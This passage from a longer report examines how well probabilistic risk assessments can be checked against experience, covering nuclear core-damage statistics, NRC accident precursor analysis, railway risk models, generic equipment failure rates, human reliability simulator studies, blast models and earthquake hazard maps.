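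The first two rows come from the same author in the same year. The longer list includes the Sodium Reactor Experiment, an early test reactor cooled by liquid metal, which has little relevance to modern power stations. The first row covers only reactors similar to those at Fukushima. That grouping makes sense if the design was to blame, but a group chosen because it has just had three accidents will have a high accident rate.

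The count also depends on how core damage is defined. Siu and colleagues list PRAs in which core damage begins when the water falls to the top of the fuel with no prospect of refilling soon, and others in which the fuel must also heat up and oxidise. Three Mile Island meets all of these definitions, since its fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered. A milder accident might count as core damage in some studies but not others.

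Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three matters more. Three is correct for estimating the average number of cores destroyed per reactor-year. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence, just as ten leaks from one batch of bad gaskets were not ten independent failures. The choice makes a large difference when testing a model against the record. Recent PRAs for 61 American reactors give an average of about five core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 15,400 reactor-years in the third row should have produced 0.77 accidents.

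| How the accidents are counted | Number | Chance of at least this many if the PRA average is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fermi 1 and three at Fukushima | 6 | 0.015% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 4 | 0.8% |
| The same, without Fermi 1, an early fast breeder reactor | 3 | 4.3% |

An analyst who uses the first row would reject the PRA average outright. The third row is only moderately strong evidence against it, and weaker than 4.3% suggests, because the researchers made their counts just after an accident. Even so, all three counts suggest that the world's reactors have probably had more core damage accidents than expected at the rate American analysts now calculate for American plants.

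The average of five per 100,000 is the same figure that Rasmussen's team reached in 1975, but Siu and colleagues call the similarity largely coincidental. The newer PRAs include fires, floods and earthquakes, for which the older study gave no core melt frequencies, so the two totals can agree only if their other parts differ.

### Why the Commission's staff prefer PRA

Dividing accidents by reactor-years gives every reactor the same rate, but Siu and colleagues argue that reactors are not interchangeable. PRA estimates for American boiling water reactors alone range from 0.4 to 8 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, depending on factors such as the number of emergency diesel generators and the earthquakes and floods expected at the site. American plants also changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, so a rate that includes the 1970s may not describe a plant today. The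 Reactor Safety Study had warned against multiplying its figure by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because it assumed that later reactors would be safer.

The staff therefore consider global statistics too coarse for regulatory decisions. When a member of the public argued that the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should have used an accident rate based on direct experience, the staff replied that the analysis had to be specific to the site. They are surely right for that purpose, since an owner cannot use a worldwide average to decide whether to buy another generator. Many of the Commission's decisions also concern a change in core damage frequency rather than the total, and some of the errors in a PRA cancel when analysts subtract one estimate from another made with the same model.

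The objection has less force when checking the PRAs as a group. If the PRAs are right on average, the number of accidents in the fleet should agree with the sum of their estimates, however much the plants vary. Changes over time are a better objection, but an analyst can allow for them by comparing the accidents in each period with the estimates made for that period. American PRAs from the mid-1990s implied about ten accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. At five to ten accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number over the whole American record is 0.2 to 0.4, and one occurred.

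This is compatible with the PRAs, but also with a much higher rate. Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range for the American record of 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. They attribute the fall in PRA estimates since the 1990s partly to plant improvements and partly to changes in modelling. The record is far too short to show how much of the fall came from the improvements.

They also concede that the global figures have some value. A large gap between the statistics and the PRAs, together with knowledge of how the accidents unfolded, can prompt analysts to re-examine their usual methods. One of the post-Fukushima estimates also included the Commission's data on precursors, the events that came close to causing core damage.

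The stated uncertainty ranges remain a weak point. In most of the full PRAs from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the top of the range was nearly ten times the bottom or more. Some of these ranges were narrower than the 25-fold range in the Reactor Safety Study, which the Lewis review had already criticized as too narrow. The 1980s ranges typically covered only uncertainty about the model's inputs, such as how often a pump fails, and left out the possibility that the model was wrong or had missed a kind of accident. The staff themselves say that the uncertainties in PRA results "involve orders of magnitude".

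Further operating experience will take a long time to show which accident rate is right. A fleet of 100 reactors has a 90% chance of running for 20 years without an accident if the rate is five per 100,000 reactor-years, and about a 46% chance if it is the worldwide rate of 39. The fleet would need about 77 years without an accident to exclude the worldwide rate at 95% confidence, and its owners would have replaced most of the reactors by then.

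### Accidents that kill many people

A complete risk model also predicts how much harm accidents do, which is harder to test. Siu and colleagues list the radioactive iodine released in the three major power reactor accidents. Three Mile Island released 0.55 terabecquerels, Fukushima 130,000 and Chernobyl 1.2 million. Chernobyl accounts for about 90% of the total, and in 1986 it raised the average release per accident to about a million times the 1985 figure, which was based on Three Mile Island alone. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because rare extreme cases contribute much of the total.

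Deaths in railway accidents raise the same difficulty, although railways have far more accidents to count. *Review of LU and RSSB Safety Risk Models* (Taig and Hunt, 2012), written for the rail regulator, examines two British models. One is London Underground's, and the other is the Rail Safety and Standards Board's Safety Risk Model, which covers the national network, where passengers made over 1.3 billion journeys a year. The national model divides accidents into 121 types, from derailments to falls on station stairs. Its analysts use the accident record to estimate the frequency and consequences of common accidents, and rely more on fault trees and event trees for accidents too rare to give useful statistics. They then combine deaths and injuries into a single total, counting each injury as a fraction of a death.

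Analysts build a risk model partly from past accidents, so its agreement with those accidents is a poor test. They would need to keep one version of the model unchanged and compare it with accidents from later years. Even then, comparing total deaths could mislead. Suppose a model predicts an average of ten deaths a year. Six come from accidents that kill one person each, and the other four come from a disaster that kills 100 people once every 25 years on average. The model predicts 100 deaths in ten years, but even if it is exactly right, the actual total will almost never be close to that.

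| Disasters in ten years | Chance | Expected total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 60 |
| One | 27% | 160 |
| Two or more | 6% | 260 or more |

In two decades out of three, the model will seem pessimistic by 40 deaths. In the rest it will seem far too optimistic.

An analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing the actual total with the full range of totals the model allows, instead of with the average. A record of 60 deaths is then consistent with the model. But it is just as consistent with a model that has no disasters, or one in which they happen once in 100 years, so passing the test is weak evidence about disaster risk, the part of the model that matters most. Testing the accident types separately helps. Ten years of data can show whether the estimate for single-death accidents is about right, and that check doesn't depend on whether a disaster happened to occur.

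Real accidents come in many sizes. If accidents that kill more than ten people are a tenth as frequent as those that kill more than one, and accidents that kill more than 100 are a tenth as frequent again, each tenfold range of size contributes equally to the expected deaths. If the maximum is 1,000 deaths, a third of the expected total comes from accidents that kill more than 100 people, which are fewer than one in 100. The record may contain no accidents of that size, and the first one will change the average considerably.

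Taig and Hunt complained that neither railway model indicated the uncertainty in its results. Without that, someone who has only the headline total cannot tell whether a year with half the predicted harm is surprising. They still thought the models gave a richer and more robust picture of current risk than recent accident statistics alone, and they advised the regulator to rely on them when setting its priorities. London Underground had proposed its model after the King's Cross station fire, to find out whether other disasters of that size were possible. The model identified flooding as one, and the company then used the model to guide spending on flood protection. A count of past accidents could not have revealed this risk, because no such disaster had yet happened, but the model could reveal it even if its total was inaccurate.

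### When assessors disagree

Rae and colleagues found only a few direct comparisons between predictions and outcomes, including a probabilistic risk assessment of NASA's Space Shuttle and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's updates of its reliability data. Such comparisons are possible only for frequent events, which are usually subsystem failures rather than whole accidents. When the accident record is too short to test a model's estimate of total risk, researchers can at least compare one assessment with another.

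*Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares estimated core damage frequencies for 11 Japanese reactors and 26 American ones of the same generation and broadly similar design. It covers only accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant while it is producing power, and it removes internal flooding from the American figures where possible. The Japanese estimates average 2.5 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. The paper puts the American average about ten times higher, although the plants in its table give a ratio closer to seven. By these estimates, some of the older Japanese reactors are as safe as new American designs, or safer.

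The paper found only part of the explanation in the plants themselves. Japanese owners added emergency equipment after Fukushima, but an earlier assessment suggests that one major addition, a separate backup facility, only halves the core damage frequency. Some Japanese reactors switch their emergency cooling to a new water source automatically, which removes a chance for human error, but so do some American ones. The inputs also differ, with Japanese data giving lower failure rates for several important components, including emergency generators and pumps, in some cases by a factor of about ten.

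Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low figures reflect data and modelling choices and are not a direct measure of safety. This is plausible but unproven. They did not recalculate any PRA with the other country's data, so they cannot say how much each choice contributes. They also did not examine maintenance in detail, and better maintenance may really make Japanese pumps fail less often. The operating record cannot be used to choose between these explanations, because the 11 reactors would be expected to have only 0.0006 accidents in 20 years at the Japanese rate and about 0.006 at ten times that rate.

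Real differences in risk are less likely between plants that are nearly identical. Lochbaum (2000) compared two such plants, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of the nuclear industry. Both plants used the same standardised design, but according to the owners' PRAs, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. In Tennessee, the owner of the Watts Bar and Sequoyah plants first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then recalculated and found it only twice as likely. Lochbaum attributed such differences to the lack of minimum standards for the calculations. American analysts have since adopted a common standard and peer review, which should reduce them.

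The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant, which Amendola, Markert and Fabbri each reported. The organisers wanted to learn how practice varied between countries and why. The teams received the same source data but could choose their methods. Rae and colleagues report that estimates for the same event, civilian deaths from a gas release, commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude and sometimes by as many as six. They found no study that contradicted these results.

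If two teams' estimates for the same plant differ by six orders of magnitude, such as one accident in 100 years and one in 100 million years, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Comparing the estimates reveals this without waiting for an accident. If the regulator's limit is one accident in 50,000 years, whether the plant passes depends on which team its owner hires.

Agreement between the teams would not have shown that they were right, because they all used the same data and would have shared any error in it. A regulator could reduce the spread by requiring everyone to use one method, but if that method left out a type of accident, every team would leave it out. The Japanese estimates may be an example. They all lie within a factor of six of each other, while the American ones vary by a factor of more than 40. The Japanese plants may be more alike, but their analysts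 also generally work from the same national standards, so the estimates would probably be close together whether or not they were accurate.

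## Using near misses when accidents are too rare to count

American power reactors have had only one core damage accident, but they have had many events in which some safeguards failed and the rest held. Engineers call such an event a precursor, or near miss, because further failures would have turned it into an accident. In 1978, the Lewis review recommended studying precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

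### From an event report to a probability

The programme uses the reports that every plant must by law send to the NRC when a safety function fails or degrades. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, considers compliance virtually complete because the NRC stations inspectors at each plant and the penalties are severe. Analysts discard most of the reports, many of which concern a single component whose backup still worked. They keep an event if a whole safety function failed, two or more functions degraded, or something unusual, such as a total loss of grid power, made the safety systems necessary.

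The analysts then place each remaining event on an event tree. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and leave the other branches at their usual probabilities, even for safeguards that worked during the event, since those might have failed. The result is the event's conditional core damage probability, the chance that core damage would have followed given what had already gone wrong.

A hypothetical reactor loses grid power 0.04 times a year on average. Its emergency diesel generators fail once in 100 demands. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can then cool the core without electricity until the grid returns, but the pump fails one time in 10. The model therefore predicts 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00004 core damage accidents a year, or four per 100,000 reactor-years.

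| What happened | Grid lost | Diesels fail | Pump fails | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, diesels failed, pump worked | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grid lost, diesels worked | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Test found the diesels out of order | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00016 |

When a test finds the diesels out of order, nobody knows how long they had been that way. If the plant tests them every 30 days, the analyst assumes they were out for half the interval, and the chance of losing the grid in those 15 days is 0.0016. This convention can overstate the duration. In February 1973, a test at the Maine Yankee plant found that ice had jammed valves supplying two emergency pumps. The programme's entry, included in the papers of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1983), gives the duration as 360 hours (15 days), although the ice storm had struck earlier the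 same day.

To estimate an accident rate, the analyst adds up the conditional probabilities that each recorded near miss would have led to an accident, then divides by the reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that a precursor analysis, unlike a PRA, adds up only events that occurred, so their frequencies come from the operating record.

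Suppose 50 of the imaginary reactors run for ten years and have one grid loss with failed diesels, 19 with working diesels, and ten tests in which the diesels were found out of order. The probabilities that these events would have led to an accident add up to 0.12. Dividing by 500 reactor-years gives 24 accidents per 100,000, six times the model's figure. Most of this estimate comes from the one grid loss with failed diesels, and under the model there is an 18% chance of at least one such event. The gap is therefore weak evidence against the model, though a count of accidents would almost certainly have been zero and would not have revealed the gap.

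### The first study

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied the method to events from 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They and their colleagues screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors. In 52 of these, the conditional probability of severe core damage was at least one in 1,000. From 432 reactor-years of operation, they estimated 170 to 450 severe core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure of five.

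Three events account for most of the total. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because the core was actually damaged. A fire that burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 counted as about 0.4. A 1978 incident at Rancho Seco counted as 0.25. A light bulb led to the loss of instruments there, and a steam generator boiled dry. At the upper estimate, the other 49 events together add about 0.3.

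The study also compared individual frequencies and failure probabilities from the Reactor Safety Study with the record, and many agreed within a factor of ten. Auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators, was an exception. It had failed about 1.1 times per 1,000 demands, 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, though the new figure was based on only eight events.

William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that produced the study, warned in its preface that the core damage estimate might be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high. He thought it quite likely that the study and the PRAs did not differ significantly.

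### The dispute with the industry

In September 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. Dividing by thirty gives 6 to 15 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, close to the Reactor Safety Study's figure. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), an assessment by the NRC's research director, lists INPO's reasons. INPO argued that the study behind the estimate used event trees that did not adequately represent the equipment at each plant, gave operators too little credit for improvising, and included some irrelevant failures. INPO also allowed for the repairs and new procedures that followed Three Mile Island and other serious events, and it extended the operating time into 1982 without adding any precursors from the later years.

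Two groups reached very different estimates for the Browns Ferry fire. Minarick and Kukielka assumed that the fire had certainly disabled the high-pressure cooling systems. INPO put the chance of losing that function at one in 20 and estimated the probability of core damage at below 0.004, about a hundredth of their figure. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), a separate team at the same firm as Minarick and Kukielka, tried to explain the difference in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. One small pump had kept running throughout the fire, and they calculated that the operators could have raised its flow to about 225 gallons a minute by opening one valve. About 218 would have been enough to keep the core covered 40 minutes after shutdown.

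The operators did not open the valve and saved the core by other means. INPO's low figure therefore depends on a judgement about what people would have done during the fire if those means had failed, and one fire is not enough evidence to tell whether that judgement was right. INPO's probabilities were lower than the study's in all but one of the cases it reassessed. Basin and colleagues attributed this largely to systematic differences in judgement between the two groups.

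Disagreement about the near misses cannot explain a thirtyfold difference. Even if INPO had counted every near miss as zero, one accident in 432 reactor-years would still give a rate of about 230 per 100,000. To get far below that, INPO had to discount Three Mile Island. Adding accident-free years while leaving out their precursors lowers the rate even if the plants have not improved. Allowing for repairs is more reasonable, but it turns an estimate of past risk into a forecast of future risk, whose accuracy depends on how well the repairs work.

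Minogue made a similar adjustment. The published PRAs gave an average of about 30 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, which he considered "not inconsistent" with the precursor results once he left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. He assumed that the fixes had worked. Using the study's upper figure, the remaining events imply a rate of about 70 per 100,000 reactor-years, so the two methods roughly agree, but only with those three events excluded.

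The next study covered 1980 and 1981. Sattison gives its estimate as 16 per 100,000, compared with 230 per 100,000 for the earlier period. Plants reported precursors about as often as before, but the events were less serious. Minogue, who had only a draft of the study, thought the risk had probably fallen but would not say by how much.

### What goes wrong when near misses are added up

A precursor analysis is only partly independent of the model it tests. In the invented example, the record shows how often the diesels fail, but the one-in-ten failure probability for the steam-driven pump still comes from the model. If the pump fails half the time, the model and the precursor estimate are both too low by a factor of five, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Minogue called core damage frequency the least reliable of the programme's results because it lies at the end of the tree,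 where most of the calculation is extrapolation. He had more confidence in the ranking of events by seriousness, as did Basin and colleagues.

Minarick and Kukielka took many of their failure probabilities from the event reports. Since 1994 the programme has used much more detailed models of individual plants, which represent each event better but rely more heavily on PRA. The NRC also uses the programme's findings to improve the models, so it can no longer test them against the same events.

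Adding up the probabilities can also count the same risk more than once. Suppose every number in the invented tree is right. In 2,500 reactor-years, the reactors should lose the grid 100 times, and the diesels should fail on one of those occasions. The expected number of core damage accidents is 2,500 × 0.00004 = 0.1. In the sum, however, the 99 losses with working diesels add 0.001 each and the one with failed diesels adds 0.1, for a total of about 0.2. If the diesels are out of order 1% of the time, tests will also reveal 25 reactor-years of outages. The grid should fail once in that time, so the outages add another 0.1. The total is then about three times the correct value, because the analyst has counted the same combination of lost grid and failed diesels in three ways.

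The study allowed approximately for multiple counting. Minarick also told the advisory committee that the true figure might be a third of the upper estimate, because the calculation had ignored dependencies between failures.

Giving an actual accident a probability of 1 causes a related error. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have destroyed the core. If ten identical events each have a 10% chance of becoming an accident, their probabilities add up to 1. If one of them becomes an accident and the analyst raises its probability to 1, the total rises to 1.9. The analyst could instead give the accident a lower probability, but that number has to come from a model, and people may reasonably distrust a model that assigns a low probability to an accident that has already happened.

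### Events that never become data

The number of precursors also depends on what plants must report and what analysts choose to include. From 1984 the NRC required a detailed report every time a reactor shut down automatically. From 1987 the programme's main results left out events with a conditional probability below one in a million. The count above that threshold fell from 33 in 1987 to five in 1997, but the screening rules and models changed repeatedly in between, and Sattison warns against reading the figures as a trend in risk. The same caution would apply to AI developers' incident disclosures. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or the reports contained too little information.

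Analysts can also overlook precursors. When the first study's team reread a tenth of the reports, they found four precursors they had missed, which suggested that they had caught about 83% of them overall. A member of the NRC's staff complained that the study had given a low probability to an event at the Davis-Besse plant that closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. Minarick replied that the plant's report had not contained enough information about how the emergency cooling was cut back.

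Basin and colleagues note that an accident sequence may be missing from both the precursor record and the PRAs, because it has never begun and nobody has thought of it. Precursors do help when a sequence that the PRAs omit begins but stops short of an accident. Basin and colleagues found that a 1979 loss of cooling water flow at Oyster Creek did not appear in the plant's unpublished PRA. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010, a serious gap that the NRC learned of without an accident.

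### Fewer events, and a proposal to pool them

The programme now has far fewer events to analyse. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 165 event reports from American plants in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors. Reports and potential precursors both rose from 2023 but remained close to historical lows. In the 1970s, a much smaller fleet produced more than ten times as many reports a year, under different reporting rules.

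Wheatley and colleagues propose combining precursors from many countries and analysing them with simpler, standardised models, because a full PRA is too elaborate for this purpose. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 10,000 pages of documentation. The simpler models would estimate each event's conditional probability to within about a factor of ten, which may be good enough for an average over many reactors.

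In a first attempt, they estimated that the American core damage frequency fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They concluded that the record supports current PRA estimates of fewer than ten accidents per 100,000 reactor-years for American plants. This support is partly circular, because the American conditional probabilities come from PRA models. They also estimated about ten accidents per 100,000 reactor-years for northern and western Europe and Canada since Three Mile Island, and about 50 for eastern Europe over its whole history, even excluding Chernobyl.

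The figures from outside the United States are much rougher. The group's companion paper, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), reports that only the United States has published its precursor results. For other countries, the researchers converted scores on the international severity scale into probabilities. The scale runs from 0 to 7, but a near miss cannot score above 3, however close it came to disaster.

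Countries also differ in how much they disclose. North America accounts for 55% of the database's events relevant to core safety but only 29% of the world's reactor-years, while northern and western Europe accounts for 23% of the events and 37% of the reactor-years. The rate of events per reactor-year is therefore about three times as high in North America. Some of the difference may be real, but the American regulator also publishes unusually full records, and the two effects cannot be separated using the database.

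## Testing the parts of a risk model separately

Precursor analysts still take some failure probabilities from the model they want to check, such as the one-in-ten chance that a steam-driven pump fails. Engineers can often test such numbers directly, by counting pump failures or watching operators handle a simulated emergency. Testing one component or assumption of a risk model when nobody can test the whole is called partial validation. Uplift studies do this for AI by measuring how much a model improves people's performance at a task relevant to harm. The four kinds of component below come from older industries, and tests can establish much more about some of them than about others.

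### Equipment failure rates

A single plant rarely has enough failures to give a reliable rate, so analysts look up a generic one in a handbook. Dutch authorities use such rates in land-use planning, for instance to decide how close people may build homes to a chemical works. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) used a historical review to evaluate how credible the Dutch rates were and proposed a way to update them.

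The risk consultancy DNV had an internal guideline for liquefied natural gas (LNG) that gave a leak rate for the hoses used to load and unload ships. In DNV's *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency*, a company analyst traced the citations for that rate back through more than 40 years of reports.

| Source | Hose failures per million hours | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk assessment manual, 2009 | 40 leaks and 4 ruptures | The Purple Book |
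| Purple Book (Dutch government guidelines), 1999 | 40 leaks and 4 ruptures | The COVO study for ruptures, with an assumed ten leaks per rupture |
| COVO study of Dutch industrial sites, 1981 | 4 ruptures if lightly stressed, 40 if heavily stressed | Welker and Jacobs |
| Welker, on LNG ships, 1976 | 20 ruptures, doubled for ships | Mainly Green and Bourne, plus judgement |
| Green and Bourne, a reliability textbook, 1972 | 4 failures if lightly stressed, 40 if heavily stressed | Unspecified past experience |
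| Jacobs, on a domestic washing machine, 1971 | 4.12 failures | Not given |

The analyst never found the number of hoses or failures behind the figures. The rupture rate came either from washing machines or from an unknown source in the nuclear industry, and the leak rate came from a ratio the Dutch government had assumed. Nobody could confirm that the textbook's "failures" were ruptures.

Better data would not have been hard to collect. By the Dutch figures, ten terminals that each use a hose for 2,000 hours a year would average about eight leaks and 0.8 ruptures in ten years. Eight leaks are enough for a rough test of the leak rate, but testing the rupture rate would take a larger group of terminals. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute that published the 2009 manual, reported at a meeting in March 2025 that a researcher had delivered a large new model of loading failures (RIVM, 2025).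 RIVM wanted to try the model on a concrete case to examine its basis.

Even when the data are known, there may be very few of them. The Flemish government also publishes a handbook of failure rates, which divides sudden vessel failures equally between outright ruptures and releases that last ten minutes. Vlaanderen's *Achtergrondinformatie Handboek Faalfrequenties 2009* (2009) traces this split to an earlier report that recorded two such failures, one of each kind. At 95% confidence, one rupture in two failures is compatible with a true rupture share anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

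Estimating a failure rate also requires a count of the equipment that could have failed. HSE's *The major accident failure rates project* describes a joint British and Dutch effort to find out whether generic rates could be updated using data on accidental releases and on the population of equipment in which they occurred. Investigators don't write reports about vessels that did not leak, so someone has to count the vessels separately.

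An analyst who has some data from the plant can combine it with the generic rate by Bayesian updating. The usual prior for a failure rate is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. After *k* failures in *T* years, the updated distribution is also a gamma, with a mean of

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*).

The prior therefore has the same weight as a record of *a* failures in *b* years. Suppose the handbook lists a valve failure rate of 0.01 per year, and the plant's own valves have failed 3 times in 100 valve-years. The plant's record alone gives a rate of 0.03 per year. The updated rate depends on how many valve-years of experience the analyst thinks the handbook figure should count as.

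| Weight given to the handbook rate | Calculation | Updated rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 failures in 10 years | 3.1 / 110 | 0.028 |
| 1 failure in 100 years | 4 / 200 | 0.020 |
| 10 failures in 1,000 years | 13 / 1,100 | 0.012 |

With the middle prior, the 90% range for the rate moves from 0.0005–0.030 to 0.007–0.039. The numbers of failures and years behind the handbook's rate would help the analyst choose *a* and *b*, but neither number is available for the hoses, so any choice of weight is a guess.

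Updating a rate does not test it, because the formula always gives a number between the handbook's rate and the plant's, even if the two are inconsistent. The analyst has to compare them before updating. If the true rate were 0.01, there would be an 8% chance of three or more failures in 100 years, so this record is only a mild reason to doubt the handbook.

Tests of equipment failure rates usually cover small failures better than large ones. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes a model that multiplies the rate of all pipe failures by the probability that a failure is a major rupture. Operating records are sufficient to estimate the overall failure rate but often not the rupture probability, which analysts estimate partly from expert judgement and fracture calculations. A decade of leak records could therefore confirm the overall failure rate even if the rupture probability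 were wrong by a factor of ten.

A failure rate that is correct for the equipment it came from may also be wrong for the equipment in the safety case. In *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study*, Attia and Sinha applied a widely used oil and gas risk model to an offshore gas platform. The model's generic failure rates represented refineries and petrochemical plants, and the database behind them covered no offshore equipment.

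### Human error

Risk models also need probabilities of human error, such as the chance that a control-room crew misreads an emergency. Analysts estimate these using human reliability analysis (HRA). They define a task and a deadline, consider what would make the task harder, such as confusing instruments or lack of time, and convert these factors into a probability of failure. There are several HRA methods, and until recently nobody had compared their predictions with crews' performance on a large scale.

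The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* reports such a comparison. Fourteen crews of licensed operators responded to four emergencies in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. In two, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, which transfers heat from the reactor's cooling water. In the other two, the steam generators lost their water supply. Each type had a basic and a more complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts received detailed descriptions of the emergencies and predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

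One task was to start emergency cooling, by pumping water into the reactor and letting it out through relief valves, before the steam generators boiled dry. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews produced usable data. All ten succeeded in the basic version, but seven failed in the complex one. Under the procedure, crews were supposed to start once two water levels had fallen below 12%, but in the complex version two of the three level readings were faulty, so the readings could never meet that condition.

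Only one of the three successful crews noticed the faulty readings and started the cooling in time. The other two had mistakenly let the reactor pressure rise, which happened to trigger a different instruction to start the cooling. A count of successes would not have shown this, so the researchers gave more weight to how crews behaved than to the failure rates.

The teams' predictions for the same task varied widely, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. The spread was a factor of ten or slightly more in the emergencies without feedwater, and up to about a hundred in those with a ruptured tube. Many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest tasks. One predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for a task that every crew failed. That team assumed that crews who reached the right procedure would understand the situation, and used a method whose developer claims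 it generally errs on the side of caution.

No method was consistently more pessimistic than the others, yet regulators often assume that a particular method gives an upper bound and use it to screen out unimportant errors. The predictions were better at ranking the tasks. Together, they broadly matched the order of difficulty observed in the ruptured-tube emergencies, although individual teams often got the order wrong.

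The study provided much less information about easy tasks. If 14 crews all succeed, the 90% range for the failure probability runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 13 in 100, so predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can both fall within it. Simulator results can show that an analyst was too optimistic about a hard task, but they cannot confirm the small probabilities that a risk model assigns to routine ones.

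Only one team used each method in the Norwegian study, with one exception, so the researchers could not separate a poor method from a poor analyst. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second study designed to separate the two. Nine teams made predictions for four crews at an American plant's training simulator, and four of the methods had two teams each. The crews faced three emergencies, which gave usable data on four tasks. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two.

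Many teams again underestimated the probability of failure on the hardest task. Four failures out of four would be unlikely if the true probability were much below one half. For most tasks, teams that used the same method agreed to within about a factor of ten. Much of the remaining difference came from decisions that the methods left to the analysts, such as which steps to time and whether to assume a crew would notice and correct its own mistake.

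Most methods put the tasks in roughly the right order, and the predictions arguably varied less than in Norway. But several things had changed at once. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers. Some had taken part in the first study, and most knew its results. They may also have found American crews easier to predict. The improvement is encouraging, but it does not show how well an analyst would do on an unfamiliar plant without that preparation.

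Simulators also leave out much of what people do at a plant. Both studies covered only the control room, so they could not test estimates of maintenance errors. The crews in Norway worked without one of their usual operators and used screens unlike the controls at their home plant. People may also behave differently in a simulator than at a real reactor.

### Physical consequences

Consequence models predict what happens after a release, such as how far a gas cloud drifts or how strong a blast is. These predictions are conditional, so an engineer might calculate the pressure 200 metres away if a cloud of a certain size ignites. One well-documented explosion can show that such a prediction is badly wrong, whereas one accident is usually weak evidence about an accident rate.

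In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the vapour formed a large cloud and ignited. The blast was far stronger than the standard models of the time predicted for a cloud on largely open ground. Investigators had to estimate the pressures from the damage to cars and buildings, and these estimates were rough but good enough to expose a large error. They don't show how often tanks overflow or how often the vapour ignites, so even a corrected blast model leaves those parts of the risk untested.

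Accidents like this are rare, and engineers more often compare one calculation with another. RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift omgevingsveiligheid Toelichting* (2025), which explains the Dutch rules for calculating risks to people near industrial sites, gives an example involving fireballs. Under the Purple Book, analysts had to assume that everything in a burst tank feeds the fireball. After a review of the modelling, the rules now set the share of the contents in the fireball at three times the fraction of the liquid that evaporates as the pressure drops, up to the full contents. If a fifth of the liquid evaporates, the fireball contains 60% of the tank's contents. The review concluded that this was still conservative enough.

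The Dutch rules also prescribe a software package, and a new version can change the results for an unchanged plant. For a break in a pipe attached to a vessel, an older version left the pipe's contents out of the release. The current version includes them, so the same inputs give a larger release.

Attia and Sinha found a much greater sensitivity in the model they applied to the offshore platform. The model classifies each release as continuous or instantaneous using one of two criteria, and the choice of criterion changed the calculated toxic consequences by a factor of more than 31. The probability that the gas ignites came from expert judgement and did not vary with the size or rate of the release. Analysts can discover both weaknesses without an accident, but they need measurements from a real release or an experiment to tell which of two calculations is correct.

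### Natural hazards

Earthquake hazard maps are probabilistic, which makes them harder to test than a blast model. A typical map gives the level of shaking at each place that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which is equivalent to about once every 475 years on average. Researchers can compare that level with the shaking that instruments or damage reports later record.

Stronger shaking at one town does not refute the map, because a correct map allows for it in one town out of ten every 50 years. Someone can fairly make the same argument after any single disaster, including the tsunami at Fukushima, but if they make it every time, nothing could contradict the map. Testing the map requires many places, chosen before researchers know where the earthquakes struck.

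Suppose 100 towns are so far apart that no earthquake affects two of them. If the map is correct, shaking should exceed the mapped level in about ten of the towns over 50 years. The chance of it doing so in 20 or more is only about 0.2%, so 20 would be strong evidence against the map.
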